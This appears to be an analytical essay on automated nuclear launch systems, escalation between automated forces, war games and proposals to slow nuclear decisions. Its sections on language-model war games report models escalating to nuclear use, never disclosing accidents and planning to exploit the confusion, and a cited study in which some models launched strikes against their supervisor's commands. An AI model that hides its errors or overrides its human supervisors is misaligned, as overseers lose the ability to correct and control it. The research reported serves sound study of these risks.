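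Perimeter's most important safeguard in a fast conventional exchange is that it requires nuclear explosions before a launch. Drones and cyberattacks might cut Moscow's communications, but they would not cause a nuclear explosion. The danger rises sharply after the first nuclear explosion. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated a single detonation as an accident and held their fire. A reserve post that had lost contact would not know about that decision, and a fully automatic post could not make it for them. Jamming an activated Perimeter could bring a launch closer, whereas jamming can stop a drone that is designed to shut down when it loses contact.

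When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis. Keeping it off until then limits how long the danger lasts, but communications are also most likely to fail during a crisis.

### Did Perimeter make it easier to wait?

Hoffman, quoted in The War Zone, argues that Perimeter relieved Soviet leaders of an impossible decision. A leader who could not tell whether a warning was real could activate the system and leave the decision to launch to the officers in the bunker. If the warning was false, no warheads would arrive and the officers would have no reason to launch. During the false alarm of September 1983, for example, the leaders could have activated Perimeter and waited.

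According to Podvig, Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough to make launch on warning a safe choice, so planners concentrated on retaliating after an attack. They also did not need most of their weapons to survive. In one Soviet document, the assumption was that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

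Korobushin's testimony, however, suggests that Perimeter was a backup to launch on warning, not a replacement for it. He was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, and said their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and a launch decision would reach every site in 13 seconds. By his reckoning, the leaders could take more than 10 minutes to decide and still fire in time.

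The two accounts are partly compatible, because Perimeter allowed leaders to wait but did not prevent them from launching early. Russia's published doctrine still allows an early launch. Since 2020 it has permitted nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and a 2024 amendment added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this language may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. The Soviet Union also never tried to explain to the United States that it preferred delayed retaliation, so any reassurance Perimeter gave Soviet leaders did little to calm American ones.

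### Are automated threats more effective?

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make a rival back down. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this to nuclear threats. A leader who threatens another nuclear power may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer would carry it out unless someone had programmed it to weigh the consequences.

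They tested the idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the missiles or aircraft. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

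| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

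The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Each MP also read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

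In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", at 9 to 13 percentage points. Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on. But they write that a real government would struggle to prove this, because it would not want to show a rival its code. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim might frighten the rival without the risk of an accidental launch.

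The experiments did not directly test whether adding a stop weakens a threat. The 2023 version included a statement that a computer would make the final decision, which the 2024 version omitted because a real system might have an override. In 2024, the automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that a possible override matters, because the two results may differ by chance. A better test would compare two automated systems, one with an announced override and one without.

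### Pressure from faster rivals

A military may also remove its pauses because it fears being too slow. Suppose an air defence system detects a missile 25 seconds before impact and needs 12 seconds to intercept it. A 10-second pause for human approval leaves 3 seconds to spare. If a rival then deploys a faster missile that hits 18 seconds after detection, only 6 seconds remain for approval, and the military may drop the pause. The rival then faces a faster opponent and has a reason to remove its own pauses.

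When both militaries remove the pauses, each is safer against a single missile, but both have less time to stop a runaway exchange. If removing the pauses shortens each cycle from 20 seconds to 10, an exchange with a gain of 1.2 grows a hundredfold in 4 minutes 20 seconds instead of 8 minutes 40 seconds.

This pressure could spread to nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that faster conventional war could make a state fear rapid defeat and so become more willing to automate its nuclear launch before an enemy can kill its leaders. In 2019, the American defence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles left so little time to respond that the United States needed its own dead hand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reports that Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College harshly criticised the proposal,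 partly because removing people could lead to an accidental launch.

### Leaders who want to keep control

Leaders also have a strong reason to keep the ability to stop a launch system, because an automatic one takes away their choice. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to reject automatic launch systems for this reason and because such systems could malfunction or be hacked. Belyakov's proposal fits this pattern, since it did not win enough support among Soviet leaders even when many of them feared an American attack.

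Distrust of the armed forces can make a leader more or less willing to accept a system that can be stopped. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Such a leader might remove the officers who could refuse an order but keep a personal power to cancel it. This would protect the leader's control but also remove people who might notice a false alarm.

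In some circumstances, Soviet planners were prepared to give up nuclear weapons rather than fire them. Korobushin said that if a conventional attack threatened to overrun the missile silos, standard procedure was to destroy the missiles with mines and other devices. He offered this as proof that the Soviet Union had no intention of striking first, so he had a reason to stress it. But the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after losing some missiles this way.

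A state with few missiles, or with missiles that an enemy could easily find, would have more to lose from such a procedure. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear-armed states make their forces better able to survive a first strike, which would give them less reason to automate a launch. These states would also lose less by adding a stop, like the state in the first example, whose chance of retaliating fell only from 90 to 77 per cent.

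## What do war games and simulated crises show?

Researchers can't test a reset in a real nuclear crisis, so they study simulated crises played by people or software. These games offer some evidence on how a crisis between automated forces might escalate, and a little on how to limit the escalation. None of the games described here tests a pause, because none stops partway, lets the players think and then resumes.

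### RAND's game with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a war game about a future conflict in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

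Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published a move-by-move account of the game. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent out submarine hunters, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first human deaths. Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range with some damage and casualties.

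One finding in RAND's summary is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But the published sequence of events suggests that two other causes were at least as important. The Americans could not work out what the machine-designed blockade was for, and the Chinese side may have seen unmanned targets as low-risk. Blockades and submarine hunts also take days, so the game is better evidence of misunderstanding between automated forces than of a flash war.

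In RAND's war game, players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, and the allies set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise. This is a problem for anyone relying on human supervisors, because in a real crisis the signal would remove a human check when it might be needed most. RAND concluded that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the allied side, than when machines made the decisions and people were at risk, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' caution left China to choose when to escalate.

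This was a single game, with no comparison game using non-automated forces, so it cannot show how much the automation mattered. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players are more inclined to act than real leaders.

The fleets' withdrawal was the closest the game came to a reset. It separated the two sides, but the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report on the game, raised another difficulty in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argued that if a government slowed its operations to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking. This did not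 happen in the game, but a test of a pause should check for it.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run far more war games with software than with human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. In each run, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. In ten runs from a peaceful start, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose the most severe actions much more often. Some runs escalated in sudden jumps that the researchers could not easily predict. These models are now several generations old, but later studies have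 borrowed the design.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The game then revealed both actions at once. The side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that led by 5 points won outright.

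| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, where a model's game against itself counts as two. At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in 95 per cent of games. That figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the actions above that level are only threats.

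GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate further and win more often when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it lost all four matches against other models, and its median peak escalation was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games that ended on a set turn, it won six of eight, and its median peak lay between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one scenario, the leaders were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so the deadline was not the only pressure to escalate. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He adds that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, but gives no separate figures for those rounds.

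If the deadline effect is real, a pause designed to end at a known time could trigger it, because the end of the pause is itself a deadline. A side that expects to be losing by then may decide to act first.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the game raised a model's chosen action by one to three steps. These had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of happening whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything stronger, and only that model received notice of the accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war itself, and it did so once.

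No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the game prompted the models to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion, and opponents tended to interpret accidents as deliberate aggression. A pause is meant to give each side time to explain what went wrong, so it only helps if at least one side is willing to explain.

### Did any model back down?

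The models never chose any of the eight options ranging from a symbolic concession to surrender. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make it harder for a model to capitulate than to escalate. A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave a model that was trying to win little reason to concede. A concession widened the gap between the two sides' actions and so tended to lose more territory, and the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths.

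The models chose "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of choices, so Nazir and Imtiaz go too far in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* when they write that the models "never chose peace". This option is the closest on the list to a reset. In one game Claude opened with it, although the scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack. Gemini responded by easing off, and Claude then gradually escalated and won. The game shows that a return to the starting position can calm an opponent and still leave that opponent open to exploitation. Payne does not report how opponents generally responded to this choice, so the game may not be typical.

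### What lowered escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 2024 game and tried to make it less violent. They kept the eight countries, the 14 days and the peaceful start, and used one small model, Mistral-7B, for every country. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed either the model's instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and ran each version ten times.

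| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but making it write a de-escalation strategy before it acted more than halved the score and cut violent actions by over 80 per cent. The unmodified games averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across all ten runs, while the games with the de-escalation instruction had none. But ten runs are too few to rule out a rare disaster. Even if a quarter of all games contained a nuclear strike, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in ten games.

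With these changes, each country acts under different instructions from the first day, but nothing stops the game or returns it to an earlier state, so they are not resets. This seems closer to lowering the loop gain, but the scores do not clearly show a lower gain. If the gain had fallen, the percentage difference from the unmodified games should have widened as the days passed. Cutting the gain from 1.2 to 1.1, for example, would leave an exchange 8 per cent lower after one step and 68 per cent lower after 13. In this study, the difference was smaller on the final day than on average. The de-escalation instruction cut the average score by 57 per cent but the final day's score by only about 42 per cent, from 11.1 to 6.5. Low temperature cut the average score by 48 per cent and the final day's score by 40 per cent.

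So the changes may have made the countries calmer without doing much to stop escalation from rising. With ten runs per version, the final-day figures are rough, and unlike the model of the border exchange, these scores need not grow by a constant ratio. Still, Elbaum and Panter report that escalation rose to some extent under every technique.

They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting a small model with little safety training to escalate quickly. But the unmodified model scored 6.37, lower than GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87) in the original study. If the scores are comparable, the test was easier than they expected. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that.

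Every country in their game also received the same instruction, so the study cannot show what happens when only one side is restrained. Payne's games give some idea. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in one side's home territory. GPT-5.2's opponents exploited its restraint. One side's restraint can end a loop if the other side only reacts, but these opponents were playing to win.

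### Handing the decision to a person

A human veto is another possible intervention, but the evidence on it is indirect. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied when language models hand a decision to someone else (which it calls escalation) instead of acting themselves. The tasks were not military. Models differed widely in how readily they escalated, the differences could not be predicted from their size or design, and many models misjudged their own accuracy. Giving them more time to reason and telling them how serious mistakes would be brought their choices close to the best possible, and further training improved them again. These methods might help get doubtful cases to an officer, but the model would still decide which cases are doubtful.

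A veto also has to work once someone uses it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models newer than those in the 2024 game. In simulations, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A veto given only as an instruction depends on the model following it, which could be avoided by cutting the connection between the model and the weapons.

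### Do the results carry over to real forces?

Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The software that runs a border battery would also work differently from Payne's models, applying fixed rules to radar tracks in under a second, while his models wrote long assessments before every move. The turns in his games do not represent a set amount of time, so the games cannot show whether an exchange would move faster than its supervisors could respond. The games are more relevant to decision support, where a language model might draft options for a commander. Even there, they show only what the model might recommend, because no person in the games could reject its advice.

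People might also behave differently in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive, and the scenario's framing strongly affected them.

Fewer than 50 extra words in the prompt more than halved the escalation score in Elbaum and Panter's game, so wording clearly matters. Payne replies that prompts cannot explain everything, because his three models behaved very differently under the same prompts and each model's behaviour persisted when it switched sides. That is good evidence that the differences between models don't come from the prompts, but weaker evidence that the overall rate of nuclear use doesn't, because all three models were given the same alarming scenarios and scoring. For a military,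 this sensitivity to wording is useful but also dangerous, because staff could make a system less escalatory by adding a sentence, and a careless or hostile edit could undo the change.

All three companies have also released newer models since Payne's tournament, as he expected, so his percentages don't estimate how today's systems would behave. The general finding has outlasted individual models, since the studies from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all found escalation. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not remove the problem in the 2025 study. But the three studies share features such as fixed menus of actions and a crisis that the players cannot leave, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were unrelated.

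### How to test a pause directly

A direct test would compare matched games with and without a pause. It could use the invented border, with two teams setting fixed rules for the software that runs the drones and batteries, and deciding what to do next. The games would be split into three groups, which differ in what happens when firing reaches ten times its starting level. In the first group, play continues. In the second, all weapons stop for ten minutes, and the teams have not been told to expect it. In the third, the same pause occurs, but the teams have known about it since the start.

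Language models could play first, because the organisers can save a game at the threshold and continue it from the same position both with and without a pause. Human teams would remember the first ending, so the organisers would have to assign each team at random to play with or without a pause. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a precedent from early 2023, when experienced players took part in crisis games run as a randomised trial.

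The organisers would count the weapons fired in the minute before play reaches the threshold. If teams that know about the pause fire more than teams that don't, the pause has a magnet effect. After play resumes, the organisers would record the level of firing and the gain. Weapon counts are better for this than Payne's ladder, because a step numbered 850 on the ladder is not twice as severe as one numbered 425.

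| After the pause | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Same level, same gain | The pause only delayed the exchange |
| Lower level, same gain | It bought some time |
| Gain below 1 | The exchange is dying out, so the reset worked |
| Higher gain | The teams used the pause to prepare an attack |

Two additions would make the test more informative. Half the paused games could include a direct line between the teams, to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of talking. The organisers could also start some exchanges with a hidden accident and see whether the team responsible admits it during the pause, which Payne's models never did.

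The test would need many more games than Payne's 21. Suppose nuclear weapons are used in half the games without a pause and a quarter of those with one. Each group would then need about 58 games, or 174 across the three groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running that many games would be easy with software but very hard with serving officers. A trial with people might therefore have to measure the change in the gain, which every game provides, while the rate of nuclear use is measured in simulations.

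## Would slowing decisions work better than interrupting them?

An emergency stop has to work during a crisis, when there is little time to use it and rivals have little reason to trust it. A state could instead change its forces and plans beforehand so that it doesn't need an emergency stop. In a conventional exchange, that means responding more slowly or less forcefully to each of the rival's actions. With nuclear weapons, it means giving leaders more time to decide or making it less risky for them to wait.

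### Four ways to give a president more time

An American president who wanted to launch silo missiles on warning would have less than 10 minutes to decide, according to *The Author Responds*, by the physicist von Hippel (2024). Even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the flight time of the incoming missiles sets the limit, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study by Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) that Congress requested. The main proposals therefore change what the president has to decide before the incoming missiles land.

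| Option | Effect on the 10-minute limit |
|---|---|
| Ending launch on warning | Removes it; the president can wait for hours or days |
| Decide under attack | Keeps it for a first order, but adds a few hours in which to cancel |
| Taking missiles off alert | Removes it for those missiles, because crews need hours, days or weeks to ready them |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Leaves a fast launch possible, but the president loses less by waiting |

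The president is already free to ride out an attack, but may be less free in practice. General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command in the early 1990s, said its planners could not guarantee the required damage to enemy nuclear forces if the president rode out an attack. They therefore built a process that "powerfully biased" the decision towards launching before the first warhead arrived, he said in an interview quoted in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). The procedures have since changed, and Chambers and colleagues think they have improved.

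Ending launch on warning would therefore require changing the war plans as well as the stated policy. Brown and Lewis suggest that the president order the military to plan and train on the assumption that its nuclear forces will wait days or longer before retaliating. Some weapons would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm an attack.

This would remove the deadline set by the silo missiles, but a president who expects to die when the warheads land may still want to give an order first. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a policy for this problem called "decide under attack", which would let the president order retaliation at once but delay it by a few hours. Submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. The retaliation would go ahead if a real attack killed the president,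 but after a false alarm the president would still be alive and could cancel the order.

Suppose the president gives the order 10 minutes after a false warning and sets a delay of three hours. Thirty minutes after the warning, no warheads have arrived, and 2 hours 40 minutes remain to cancel the order. The missiles are still in their silos and submarines, so nobody has to destroy them in flight or persuade Moscow that the launch was a mistake.

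Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, sees only one way this could cause a mistaken strike. After a false warning and a launch order, the United States would also have to lose its whole command system, or its president with no successor available. He considers that combination extremely unlikely in peacetime. But the events may not be independent. Winnefeld notes that a cyberattack could produce a false warning, and the same attack might block the cancellation. Chambers and colleagues expect that a president would most likely face a nuclear decision well into a conventional war, when the enemy was already attacking American communications. The option is therefore weakest in the kind of crisis a flash war would create.

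It could also tempt a president to give the order too readily because the order seems reversible, as Frankel's destruct link might. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies who rely on American protection.

### What would waiting cost?

Silo missiles cannot move, so an attack may destroy them if they are not launched first. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch them quickly. They argue that it helps deter an attack because Russia could not count on destroying the missiles on the ground or on the president holding back. They consider a massive attack on American nuclear forces the least likely reason for a fast nuclear decision, but the most consequential.

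Von Hippel replies that the United States has about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, and if those do not deter an attack, a policy of launching silo missiles on warning will not either. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) estimated how many silo warheads would survive if all strategic weapons were off alert and one country launched a surprise attack with two warheads for each of the other's silos. About 88 American warheads would probably survive a Russian attack, and about 37 Russian warheads an American one. They calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each, aimed at American cities, could cause more than 115 million casualties. The arsenals have changed since 2012, but a small fraction of either would still be enough for devastating retaliation.

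The disagreement is partly about what the missiles are for. A few dozen surviving warheads are enough to threaten cities, but not to destroy a long list of military targets. Von Hippel says Strategic Command has prioritized covering every such target over avoiding a mistaken launch. Yet a fast launch might achieve little even against military targets. In October 1979, a month before the false alarm that woke him, Colonel Odom warned in a memo that American missiles launched on warning would hit "empty Soviet silos". His objection is weaker if the attacker has kept many of its missiles in reserve.

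War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the option by noting that Russia would need more than its entire force of land-based intercontinental missiles to destroy the American ones. That is a good argument for having many silos, but it has little bearing on when to launch from them, because Russia would have to use the same number of missiles whether or not the United States waited to launch.

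Making forces harder to destroy reduces the danger of waiting without removing any option, so both camps can support it. Chambers and colleagues suggest preparing to send more submarines to sea and disperse bombers in a crisis, and designing the next silo missile so that a mobile version is possible. Some advocates would go further and scrap the silo missiles, leaving the president with no weapons that had to be launched quickly. But an attacker could then hope to destroy most American nuclear forces by striking a few bases and the submarines at sea, without having to hit hundreds of silos. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, warns that AI combined with better sensors might make submarines easier to find. That would make waiting more dangerous again.

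### The race to return to alert

Taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting, physically delays a launch. Brown and Lewis list methods that range from pinning open a safety switch in each silo, through covering the silos with several metres of soil, to storing the warheads elsewhere. Burying the silos is harder to reverse than a policy, which a president can change with one call, because hundreds of silos cannot be dug out in 10 minutes.

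The main objection is that both sides would rush to reverse these steps in a crisis. The rush would be a feedback loop too, because each side's preparations would alarm the other, and the side that finished first could attack while its rival was still vulnerable. Suppose one side readies 4 missiles, and each side then responds by having twice as many ready as its rival. After the seventh response, one side would have more than 400 ready. That would take 70 minutes if each response took 10 minutes, or a week if each took a day.

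Kristensen and McKinzie reply that the race is possible today, because the United States and Russia already plan to send out more submarines, disperse bombers and load extra warheads in a crisis. Hoover Press' *Reykjavik Revisited* also argues that current forces are prone to "break-neck re-alerting". If a race happens, Kristensen and McKinzie would much rather it took three months than three hours. This is a strong argument for a longer cycle time, but a slower race still ends with every missile ready unless governments use the extra time to lower the gain.

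Their second reply is that the winner of such a race could not attack safely. They imagine two countries, each with ten missiles carrying ten warheads apiece. If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each enemy missile, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). The attacker runs about a 40 per cent risk of losing up to ten cities. That should deter a leader who believes war is avoidable, but one who is sure the other side is about to strike might accept the risk, because waiting could look worse. They leave out submarines, which would make an attack much less attractive.

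Past cases partly support the argument for taking nuclear forces off alert. President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert in 1991, and Moscow followed. NATO relaxed the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie find that none of these steps proved destabilising. But governments took them when relations were much better than they are now, and none of the cases involved a race to reverse the steps in a serious crisis. They are therefore good evidence that forces can come off alert safely, but much weaker evidence about returning them to alert.

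A gradual approach would reduce the danger. Kristensen and McKinzie would start by taking two-thirds of the American silo missiles and one older type of Russian missile off alert. By their 2012 figures, that would leave 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, so neither side would gain much by racing to re-alert the rest. But the president could still launch the remaining third of the silo missiles on warning, so this first phase would not relax the 10-minute limit.

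Verification is another difficulty. Kristensen and McKinzie quote a Pentagon official who told Congress in 1999 that many de-alerting measures could not be verified. He thought the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising because reversing them in a crisis could set off a dangerous chain of events. Chambers and colleagues add that crews might lose their skills if their missiles were off alert, and that Russia, which relies heavily on land-based missiles, has shown little interest in de-alerting.

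Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests focusing on how much usable time leaders have and treating de-alerting as only one way to increase it. By that standard, a "decide under attack" policy and the plans Brown and Lewis propose look better than storing warheads, because they add hours or days and neither side has to race to undo them in a crisis.

### Keeping fast weapons away from nuclear ones

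These nuclear measures would give leaders more time to understand a fast conventional exchange, but would not keep it from damaging nuclear forces. To prevent such damage, a military could bar its automated weapons from attacking anything the other side uses for nuclear warning or command, and require human approval for strikes nearby.

The article on AI and nuclear weapons describes a case that such a rule might prevent. An AI system with authority to attack satellites destroys some that guide the enemy's conventional weapons. Those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, so its leaders see a strategic threat, although neither side uses AI in nuclear command.

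Human approval also slows the exchange. If an officer on each side takes 60 seconds to approve each strike, an exchange with a gain of 1.2 and a 2-second cycle takes about 27 minutes to grow a hundredfold, instead of 52 seconds. If only the west requires approval, this growth takes about 14 minutes. The west can get roughly half the added delay by acting alone, though it may be hit while each officer decides. Because the rule covers only strikes near nuclear systems, the rest of the force can still defend itself at full speed.

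The west would have to know which eastern radars and satellites to avoid. An eastern government might not want to publish a list, since the west could use it to choose targets. It might also protect ordinary air defences by putting them beside a nuclear warning radar, which would put western commanders under pressure to relax the rule.

The west's restraint also does not protect its own warning radar from eastern drones. For that it would need a separate radar for nuclear warning, or a spare one far from the border. This could be a large task for the United States, because most of the systems that Chambers and colleagues describe serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

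### Slower markets

Some market designs slow trading instead of halting it. The American stock exchange IEX passes incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. The delay is meant to stop fast traders from trading against out-of-date orders on IEX when they have seen a newer price elsewhere.

IEX introduced exchange trading in alphabetical order of stock symbol, so *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) could compare stocks before and after the change. Trading costs fell on average and, according to Hu's summary in Markets Media, prices reflected new information more efficiently overall. But Zhu (2022) found that a very similar delay on another exchange, NYSE American, had a very different effect because of a few design details.

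Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a larger change, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. They studied brief gaps between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index. Whoever trades first on such a gap makes a profit. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per trade hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to become faster than one another, and the race continued. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is 1 millisecond faster benefits only if news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, or about 1 per cent of the time. The evidence for these auctions comes from a model and from data on existing markets, not from a trial.

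These delays are relevant because they reduce the reward for being fastest, and that reward is one reason militaries remove their pauses. They don't give a person time to think, and these studies did not test whether they prevent crashes. A military could copy the auctions by releasing its strikes together every five minutes, after a commander had reviewed them all. But unlike an exchange, which can delay every trader, a military can slow only itself. A faster enemy could destroy its launchers during those five minutes. The slower side would need enough spare radars and dispersed launchers to survive until its next release, just as a president needs survivable missiles in order to wait.

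### Slowing and interrupting compared

| Test | Slowing in advance | Interrupting in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work without the rival's consent? | Mostly, though de-alerting is safer if both sides do it | A one-sided pause does; a shared circuit breaker does not |
| Can the rival verify it? | It can check stored warheads, but not war plans or software | It can see that firing has stopped, but not whether the software will stop next time |
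| What does it cost if an attack is real? | Silo missiles may be lost, and some responses come late | Weapons may stop while the attack continues |

Slowing decisions depends less on a rival's consent than interrupting them does. A state can change its own war plans, approval rules and forces, and it benefits from making fewer mistakes even if its rival does nothing, so verification matters less. The article on AI and nuclear weapons likewise recommends self-imposed limits on AI, because inspectors could not verify limits agreed between states.

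The drawbacks of slowing decisions and interrupting them differ mainly in timing. A state that slows its decisions can work out in peacetime what it might lose and buy spare radars or submarines to compensate. An enemy may learn about the delay and plan around it, but cannot choose when it applies. A circuit breaker has almost no drawbacks until it trips, but an enemy may be able to trip it just before attacking.

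Slowing has the clearest advantage for missiles, because very little can interrupt them after launch. On the border, slowing and interrupting work better together. Approval rules may not lower the gain, but they would give an emergency stop time to work. If officers on both sides take 60 seconds to approve each strike, a stop that also needs 60 seconds still takes effect before the first response.

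## What have governments required and agreed so far?

Governments have mostly promised that a person, not a machine, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have promised much less about slowing an automated exchange or keeping a way to stop one.

| Commitment | What it covers | Does it bind? | Does it require a way to interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Agreement, 1971 | Accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents | Yes, as a treaty | It requires an effort to destroy the weapon, but no device for doing so |
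| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | No | No |
| French and British pledges, 2022 | Actions critical to their own nuclear decisions | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | American autonomous weapons | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Yes, if a weapon cannot keep within its limits |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general | No | It gives switching a system off as an example of a safeguard |
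| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | American nuclear safeguards | It is law, but only a statement of policy | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications | No | No |

### The American pledge and the statement with China

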